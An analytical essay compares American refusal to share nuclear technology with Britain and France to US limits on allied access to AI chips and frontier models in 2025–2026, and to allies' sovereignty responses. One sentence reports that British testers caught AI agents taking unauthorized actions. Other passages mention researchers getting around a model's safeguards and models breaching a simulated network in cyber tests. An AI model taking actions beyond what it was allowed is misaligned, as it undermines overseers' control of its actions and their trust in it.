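Prestige is a plausible motive for both countries. The chief scientist on the British program called the bomb the "discriminative test for a first class power", and warned that Britain would lose standing at home and abroad if it failed. Vaïsse's argument that France was competing with its allies also supports this explanation. But prestige was hard to separate from security for states that had relied on their rank to keep them safe. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries' decisions, defends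 the security explanation on roughly these grounds, arguing that security concerns shape both domestic politics and norms. This may well be true, but it makes the security explanation difficult to test, because evidence for other motives can also be counted as evidence for security.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans looks instead at how individual leaders think of their nation. The leaders most likely to want a bomb are those he calls oppositional nationalists, who see their country as locked in conflict with an outside enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. Both their fear and their pride lead them to want one. Lanoszka thinks de Gaulle fits this description. But de Gaulle returned to power after Gaillard had ordered preparations for a test, so his outlook can explain why the French force stayed so independent, but not why France began it. Attlee, who in August 1945 wanted to abolish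 war, fits poorly. Bevin fits better, if Perrin remembered his words correctly. Guy Mollet is the hardest leader for the theory to explain, because he opposed a French bomb when he became prime minister but presided over a rapidly growing weapons office.

Each of these explanations can account for the British and French programs without American refusal, though refusal could strengthen each motive. It gave worried leaders a reason to doubt the Americans, proud leaders a grievance, and officials an argument for their budgets. Refusal probably added to an existing desire for the bomb, most noticeably in Bevin's case among those on record.

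### Building alone

There is better evidence that refusal made the two countries build alone. Lanoszka judges that Britain would have preferred to develop its bomb with the United States, which is consistent with Attlee's appeals to Truman. French officials who worked on the joint plan with West Germany and Italy in 1957 were anxious not to upset Washington, because they wanted American help with their national program and expected to get it.

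Neither Britain nor France offered to give up national control in return for American help. Britain had refused Eisenhower's bombs, and de Gaulle refused Kennedy's missiles. If the United States had shared, each country would therefore probably still have had its own program, with advice from American engineers and very probably American parts. Britain got roughly this after 1958 and was content with it. France might have been too under the Fourth Republic, though hardly under de Gaulle.

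### Time and money

Foreign help seems to bring a country closer to having a bomb. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tested this on 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. It counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or making a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium. It excluded missiles, aircraft and ordinary reactors. Kroenig estimated how likely a country without a bomb was to acquire one in a given year, allowing for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade.

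| Comparison | Effect of sensitive assistance on the yearly chance of getting a bomb |
|---|---|
| All 156 countries | About 8 times as high |
| The 18 countries with weapons programs | About 4 times as high |
| Recipients matched with similar countries that had no help | About 13 times as high |

These figures rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. When Kroenig removed any two of those three as a check, the result was no longer statistically significant. For the 18 countries with weapons programs, the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a roughly 17-fold increase. Suppliers may also have chosen to help the countries most likely to succeed, and matching corrects only for recorded differences. Kroenig's treatment of Egypt is also confusing, because he presents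 it as a country that failed because suppliers turned it down but lists French help to Egypt with plutonium extraction in 1980.

Britain and France are not on his list of recipients, which starts with Soviet help to China in 1958. The list therefore leaves out the knowledge British scientists brought home from Los Alamos, which would qualify as help with weapon design under a broader reading. Britain's experience still fits his argument, since Britain moved fastest where it had American knowledge to draw on.

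In Kroenig's results, an industrial base mattered even more than foreign help. Countries that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 30 times as likely to get a bomb in a given year as similar countries without that capacity. Refusing to help an industrial country might therefore slow it down without stopping it, as happened with Britain and France. Britain probably lost a year or two on its plutonium plants, and being refused computers delayed the French hydrogen bomb by months.

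The difference in cost lasted longer. Quinlan calls it remarkable that France carried a burden "almost always several times higher than Britain's", and did so with much less visible agonizing. American refusal explains part of the gap, especially the cost of Pierrelatte. But France also turned down Polaris and chose to make its own missiles, so some of the expense came from a policy that de Gaulle wanted anyway.

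Withholding technology also became less effective over time. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium with far less electricity than the diffusion plants of the 1940s and 1950s. It concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and little equipment, and that, according to Kemp, access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' account of the study says that existing policies would not have prevented past programs.

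Kemp and Kroenig disagree less than they seem to. Help can speed up a program even if a determined country could manage without it, and Kroenig's three successful recipients all first got help before 1975. Kemp's argument also doesn't imply that the McMahon Act was pointless. In 1946, making fissile material required huge plants that few countries could build, so withholding knowledge mattered more then than at any time since.

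### What refusal may have prevented

Defenders of refusal can concede that Britain and France got their bombs anyway, but argue that sharing might have helped more countries follow them. Kroenig describes how assistance that began with Soviet help to a single ally passed from one country to the next. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In less than a decade, France turned Israel's program from one small research reactor into one that could produce weapons. If the United States had taught France more, France would have had more to pass on. Sharing with France might also have led West Germany to ask for the same, as Kennedy feared.

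Delay can be useful even when a program would eventually succeed. In Sweden and Australia, the bomb's supporters lost power or lost interest before the technical work was finished. If either country had received a plutonium plant and a bomb design in the early 1960s, its next government would have had to dismantle an arsenal, which is much harder than canceling a plan. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Delay achieved much less for the Americans in Britain and France, because no government in either country was ready to stop during the years that refusal added.

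This argument applies to weapons technology, not to all nuclear assistance. Kroenig found that countries that received help with research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. He suggests that they accepted limits on weapons work in exchange for the reactors. Sweden's experience is consistent with that explanation.

### What refusal gives up

Critics of refusal reply that if an ally is going to get a bomb anyway, the United States does better to be its supplier. Lanoszka's comparison of Britain and France seems to support them. Britain relied on American missiles and had a weak currency, and he describes its nuclear force as partly subordinate to the United States. To get Polaris at Nassau, Macmillan had to agree to consider joining the Multilateral Force. France, which had a faster-growing economy and no comparable need for American help, refused to join the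 Multilateral Force and left NATO's military command in 1966.

But American officials made little use of their hold over Britain. In the mid-1960s George Ball, a senior diplomat, urged Johnson to press Harold Wilson to give up Polaris, arguing that Britain could not afford the submarines. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also thought Britain would gain from canceling. Johnson decided against it because he was fighting in Vietnam and did not want a quarrel over submarines to endanger Britain's military commitments around the world. France's strength also came partly from its economy. By 1965 it was turning its surplus dollars into gold and putting pressure on the American currency, which it could have done even with American missiles.

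The clearest success for American influence came in South Korea between 1974 and 1976, and it did not depend on sharing weapons technology. South Korea was short of energy and wanted nuclear power. The United States made the most suitable reactors and supplied most of the uranium fuel on the market outside the Soviet Union and China. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked a senior official whether South Korea would risk losing the best technology and the largest source of finance. Sneider told his British colleague that he had orders to threaten to end all economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons from the country. South Korea gave way and ratified the NPT. Its program was young and depended on foreign suppliers, whereas Britain in 1949 and France in 1958 had already paid for their plants. But South Korean scientists were still carrying out forbidden experiments with plutonium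 and enriched uranium in the early 1980s.

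## American limits on allies' access to AI chips and models, 2025–2026

In January 2025 the United States announced it would ration AI chips to most of the world, including many of its allies, but it dropped the plan four months later. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of the most capable AI models, then lifted the order after eighteen days. Since then, allies have sometimes received new American models later than American organizations.

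Some of these limits were government orders, some were requests and some were the companies' own decisions. An ally that wants access back needs to know which, because it has to persuade whoever withheld the model.

| Date | Limit | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule on chips and model weights | Commerce Department, which dropped it in May |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview for selected organizations only | Anthropic |
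| 12 June 2026 | No access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for foreign nationals | Commerce Department |
| 12 June 2026 | Shutdown of both models for all users | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 for government-approved partners first | OpenAI, under government pressure |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 for American organizations first | Anthropic, possibly at the government's request |
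| September 2026 | No new models for British testers until American tests were done | White House, as a request to OpenAI and Anthropic |

### The Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that companies would need a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the rule made large exceptions.

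Eighteen allies and partners could buy as many chips as they wanted: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the rest faced a cap, equal to roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the day over three years, which they could exceed mainly by using data centers that Washington had approved. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states faced the cap, although they belonged to NATO. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen.

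The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered the most advanced closed-weight models and largely exempted companies based in the eighteen favored countries. It applied only to copies of the weights that left the United States, so foreign customers could still use the models through hosted services.

BIS gave exporters 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have reduced dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The caps therefore never applied to any ally. The control on model weights was not enforced either, as Chris McGuire, who had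 worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026.

### Selling American AI

The new policy was to sell allies American AI in ready-made packages. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies would combine chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government would back approved packages with diplomacy and possibly loans or guarantees. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the packages would help countries build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology".

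That phrase meant less than many buyers wanted. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) explains that a partner could decide how to configure a system and what rules governed its use, but the chips, models and cloud services underneath would stay American or under American control. The administration did not generally offer partners the capacity to train frontier models at home, although in May 2025 it had signaled support for such training in the Gulf states. It also did not guarantee that access would continue, or that a partner could keep running a system if American policy changed. European officials called this risk a "kill switch". American companies, apparently passing on what foreign customers had told them, raised the same worry when the Commerce Department asked for comments on the program. The article appeared in February 2026, four months before the department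 cut foreigners off.

### Who got Mythos Preview

The American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic feared that it would let much less skilled people carry out serious attacks. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, which no government order required, the company instead offered the model to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers did.

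The initial Mythos partners named in The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* were all American: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Among allies, Britain had the best-documented early access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received Mythos Preview early and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

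Other allies had to negotiate. Many allied governments had already spent months securing access for their departments, banks and companies by June, when Anthropic said it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was still asking for access at the start of July. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was being considered for access in June and got it later.

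### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

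At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), citing a copy that Bloomberg had seen, reported that the company would now need a license to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

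The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS can send one without the public comment that usually accompanies a new rule. The order covered foreigners living in the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export," even if neither leaves the country. McGuire said the Biden administration had generally kept deemed exports out of its controls on new technology because it worried about the effect on American business.

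In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress identify the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's legal authority and call the order a significant new use of the act. The Diffusion Rule had at least dealt with things that crossed a border, whereas foreign users had only hosted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is unclear whether such access counts as an export. The government lifted the order before it had to defend its view in public.

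Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the order was already in force, with penalties threatened, and the company had few other ways to comply that evening.

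Like the law of 1946, the order made no exception for allies. It applied even to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership in which Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand share secrets with the United States. An article in the Hindustan Times observed that this put them in the same position as Russia, China or Iran. AISI also lost access, although it had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable 5's safeguards only weeks earlier. A former British intelligence official expected spy agencies to get Mythos back and said talks had already begun. Allies could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost only the newest capabilities, above all for finding software flaws.

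The administration had worried about the same kind of dependence itself, and on 5 June it issued a memorandum stating that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American national security staff relied on. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, points out that a week later the government made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments relied on.

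### The government's reasons

The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Anthropic did not mention any refusal. A source at the company said officials had raised no security concerns during pre-release testing.

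Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a risk without saying why it applied to these models, which fits Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details. Another explanation was that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never mentioned it.

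None of these reasons was about allies. If officials feared that China might use the models through front companies, that justified better checks on customers, but hardly shutting out the British government's own testers. The Hindustan Times article suggests that the administration was mainly targeting Anthropic, which it had tried to designate a supply-chain risk in February, and that foreigners may have been "collateral damage". But government concerns also held back OpenAI's next model, which counts against this explanation. Officials may simply have used the quickest legal tool they had, which restricts foreigners.

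The order was also likely to stop allies more reliably than enemies, because an allied ministry would not try to evade it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, said hackers could buy American identities on the black market to get access. Chinese users already got around Anthropic's restrictions on Claude in China fairly easily.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the reported weakness was narrow and that other public models could already do what Fable 5 had done. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

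Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and much of the evidence for its technical claims comes from the company itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. It also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Katie Moussouris, a leading expert on software flaws who read the Amazon paper, also thought the paper's techniques were mainly useful to defenders.

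Hoefer sees two standards behind the dispute. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere, which was in effect Anthropic's position. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous capability, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. He thinks the second is stronger than its critics admit, and it is easier to apply because officials need not know what every rival model can do. It would also expose allies to more cutoffs, since almost every new frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. The administration had not said publicly which standard it was using.

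### The lifting of the order

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress". The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations. Anthropic described the recipients as American, so a British engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 again, but the British government still could not.

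Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model, also came out that day, but only for a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* says that government concerns forced OpenAI to stagger the release, but mentions no order like the one Anthropic had received. OpenAI may have complied without an order because it had seen what had just happened to Anthropic, its main competitor.

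The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick said in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. Lutnick said in a public post that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026).

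Allied customers could use Fable 5 again, but most of them still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to Glasswing partners abroad. It no longer needed a license for this, but it was unlikely to ignore the wishes of a department that could stop exports again with another letter. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that in the meantime it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners take part in such decisions rather than have controls "imposed" on them.

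Helen Toner of Georgetown University had predicted in June that the ban could not last, because American AI companies employed too many foreigners to do research without them. She was right about a ban on all foreigners, but the letter of 26 June had shown that a ban could avoid this problem by exempting the companies' foreign staff but not foreign governments.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

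The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of talks. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it. According to Minval, only vetted American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at first.

AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 to test before the launch either, the Financial Times reported, though comparable American organizations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* credits the story to Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia, who said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. British officials feared this was the start of a trend, and some suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to do it. They had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined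 to comment. The company may also have had its own reasons, since the institute's testers had caught Anthropic and OpenAI agents taking unauthorized actions in August.

The Cabinet Office played the matter down. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release a week earlier. This suggests that Washington had no blanket ban on British testing at the start of September. The Next Web proposed waiting for the next launch to see whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

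That came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official defended the request, saying, "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly (2026) relays the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and notes that neither company had replied to questions. The official's claim seems inconsistent with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless the Americans had finished testing that model first. If they had, the policy was to delay British testing rather than prevent it, though even a short delay matters to an institute whose job is to find dangers before a model reaches the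 public.

AISI could not have insisted on access, because it relies on developers to hand over their models voluntarily. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, took this as proof that it "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change expected more such limits, because Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought safety in general would suffer, because AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

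Washington soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, helped, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC calls the request a ban and says it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico had described it as a request and linked it to the models released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so withholding Mythos 5.1 may still have been Anthropic's own decision.

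Britain had close access to OpenAI's models by the end of the year. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers do not have. Both models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 worth of computing. The network had no human defenders, and a setup fault gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A country that receives a new model a few months late could therefore miss a large change in what attackers can do.

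Anthropic had meanwhile made its next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to US public-sector security teams that had passed its checks. By the start of December, they could use it on an Amazon cloud service for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in the earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

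An ally may be wary of a model even after getting access to it, as India was with Mythos. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, kept its first experiments small because it did not want to expose sensitive government data to a system on someone else's servers. The hosted model was a powerful tool for finding flaws, but using it fully would have shown a foreign company where India's systems were weak.

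## What allied governments did after the June 2026 cutoff

Allied governments responded to the cutoff of 12 June 2026 mainly by promising more computing capacity. They also backed national AI companies and asked Washington for assured access, and a few said they wanted their own frontier models. For a while, European leaders argued that Europe could benefit from AI without building frontier models. By early December, few of the promises had a firm budget, and several of the largest had been made before the cutoff.

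A government that fears losing access to American models can train its own frontier model, buy computing capacity, back a national company, run open-weight models or bargain for guaranteed access. These options overlap, since a company like Mistral, the French firm that leads AI development in the EU, can spend government money on computers as well as training.

| Date | Commitment | Main kind of response |
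|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Britain's Sovereign AI fund, £500 million | National companies |
| April 2026 | Cohere of Canada agrees to take over Aleph Alpha of Germany | National companies |
| Before 12 June | Britain's plan for AI hardware, £1.1 billion | Computing capacity |
| 3 June | EU technology sovereignty package, €422 billion sought over ten years | Computing capacity |
| 8 June | Britain promises £400 million for computing | Computing capacity |
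| 12 June | Commerce Department orders the cutoff | |
| July | EU tender for up to seven large data centers, €10 billion of public money | Computing capacity |
| Autumn | Britain adds £60 million to its fund | National companies |
| 2 November | Germany aims for at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030 | Training a frontier model |
| 2 December | ASML and Mistral plan a computing project | Computing capacity |
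| 2 December | European governments and companies launch EFAI, a research laboratory | Training, still at the research stage |

### Commitments that came first

Half of these commitments, including the largest, came before the cutoff. On 3 June the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a package of measures on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the proposed laws aimed to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. The €422 billion was the Commission's estimate of the total investment, and the Commission had not decided who would pay.

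The cutoff cannot have caused these plans, any more than the McMahon Act caused Britain's first plutonium reactor. But European officials were already talking about an American "kill switch" in February, so fear of a cutoff may have caused the plans.

By the middle of 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had found 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries and the EU, 41 of them new that year, according to *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's udn. Only eighteen days of the first half of 2026 fell after the cutoff, so governments must have planned nearly all of the 41 beforehand.

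The number is also a poor measure of how many countries want a frontier model. In the same report, sovereign AI covers Saudi and Emirati data centers, Indian and Singaporean models for local languages, and British and French support for domestic firms. Most of these are not attempts to match the best American models. CNAS itself concluded that for most countries sovereign AI means managing dependence on foreign suppliers rather than ending it, by controlling the parts that matter most.

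### Alarm in June

The cutoff changed the tone of the debate within days. A European Commission spokesman said the cutoff "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted Europe to "build our own frontier AI". Édouard Philippe, the former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool its computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

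Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, drew a different lesson. She told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that catching up was worth the cost if the best American models were only a few percentage points better. Her argument depends on the gap being small, but the British tests published in December showed a much larger gap in cyberattack ability between older and newer OpenAI models.

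On 17 June, five days after the order, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian that the United States and the EU needed to be "strong partners in AI", according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026).

### Bargaining with Washington

At the same summit, Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest frontier models. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, points out that Washington could grant or withdraw this access as it liked, and that allies would compete for trusted-partner status.

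Britain had reason to expect better access to American AI than most countries. Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* cites *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors that imagined countries getting access according to how close they are to the United States. The report put Britain in the top group, because of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and most EU members in the second. Judith Dada, one of its authors, said that even committed opponents of Brexit were privately glad that Britain could make its own deals with Washington. But Britain's ties to the United States had not helped it in June, and the two countries' existing agreement on technology cooperation was on hold.

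Bargaining produced the quickest results. By October, British testers had regained access to new American models and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5, while a data center ordered in June would still have been under construction. But neither Britain nor the EU got a guarantee. Their access was to particular models, on terms that Washington or the developer could change.

In a July plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that access to them often depends on opaque processes, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026).

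Japan and South Korea already belonged to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supplies and advanced manufacturing that also includes Britain and Israel. India had joined in February. The alliance is meant to keep its members building on American rather than Chinese technology. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought unilateral control over models could undermine this effort, because it increased American leverage in the short term but gave allies a reason to look for alternatives.

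### Computing capacity

The EU's main project is a set of "gigafactories", large data centers that would combine advanced chips, cloud services and fast connections. In July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven, with €10 billion of public money, according to The National (2026). By November von der Leyen was speaking of around €30 billion, which presumably includes private investment.

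The tender came a month after the cutoff, but the plan predated the cutoff and was already late. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan had stalled over how much the EU should spend on competitiveness in its 2028–2034 budget. That argument was still unsettled five months after the cutoff. Meanwhile, the Commission's estimate of the total cost of technological sovereignty rose from €422 billion to at least €500 billion, and the Commission was still preparing a financing proposal.

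President Emmanuel Macron wrote on 1 December that France had reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical power for data center projects, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduces his post. A reservation costs much less than a data center, and developers often give up projects, so the 25 gigawatts is a poor guide to how much capacity France will have.

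Allied governments made more commitments to computing capacity, and put more public money into it, than anything else. One likely reason is that ministers who disagree about frontier models can still agree to build a data center, since a government can use the same one to train its own model, run a Chinese open-weight model or support local businesses. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, also named the shortage of computing power as the main obstacle to European frontier models.

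But nearly all of this capacity depends on American chips. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, found in August that developers had used Nvidia chips to train 92 percent of sovereign AI language models, according to udn. Washington could limit sales of the next generation of chips, as the Diffusion Rule would have done for much of the EU, though buyers would keep the chips they already had.

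Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the June package "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European under pressure from Washington. By Nolan's account, only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement, and any supplier could compete for the rest. On the other side, CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, commissioned research that put the cost of EU sovereignty rules for AI at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's highest estimate. CCIA's members stand to lose business, so the figure, reported in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, is best read as an upper limit.

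### Britain without a single plan

Most of the British money was in place before the cutoff. In the week of the order, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised £400 million at London Tech Week for computing under national control. This may be part of the £1.1 billion in the hardware plan.

The same event produced the most ambitious British proposal. Cosine, a startup about three years old, announced that it would train what it called a frontier model, Lumen Sovereign, on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. A plan to train on one national supercomputer does not make a model frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, lists BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems among the companies that agreed to help shape Lumen Sovereign. They signed memoranda of understanding, which usually don't commit the signatories to pay for anything.

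In July the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, called on the government to write an AI sovereignty plan. It also asked the government to make clear who is responsible for deciding which parts of AI Britain should control, and to invest more in domestic capability over the long term. The government had a startup fund, a hardware plan and a separate plan for adopting AI, so it was sensible to ask for a way to choose among projects as well as for money.

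By the autumn the government had not produced the plan. ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* describes the lobbying before the Budget. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, asked the Chancellor to fund a sovereign AI strategy and complained that "nothing concrete has followed" from the government's statements. Project SAIL, an industry group, wanted ministers first to define sovereign AI and to grade how much national control each kind of computing task needs. The government had just promised another £60 million for the Sovereign AI fund, an increase of 12 percent. UKAI's members would benefit from the spending it requested, but its complaint matches what the council had said in July.

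Ministers were also unsure whether companies could legally train a frontier model in Britain. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that copyright law effectively made it illegal and that energy was another obstacle. On 12 October he said that Britain wanted foreign AI companies to invest but would not accept dependence in return. While the copyright problem remains, a British company would have to train such a model abroad or take a legal risk at home, however much computing capacity the government buys.

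### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The merger of Toronto's Cohere and Heidelberg's Aleph Alpha joined two companies that governments had seen as national champions. Observer reports that the deal valued the combined company at about $20 billion, and that Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, committed $600 million to Cohere's next funding round. Investors had valued Cohere alone at $7 billion in September 2025.

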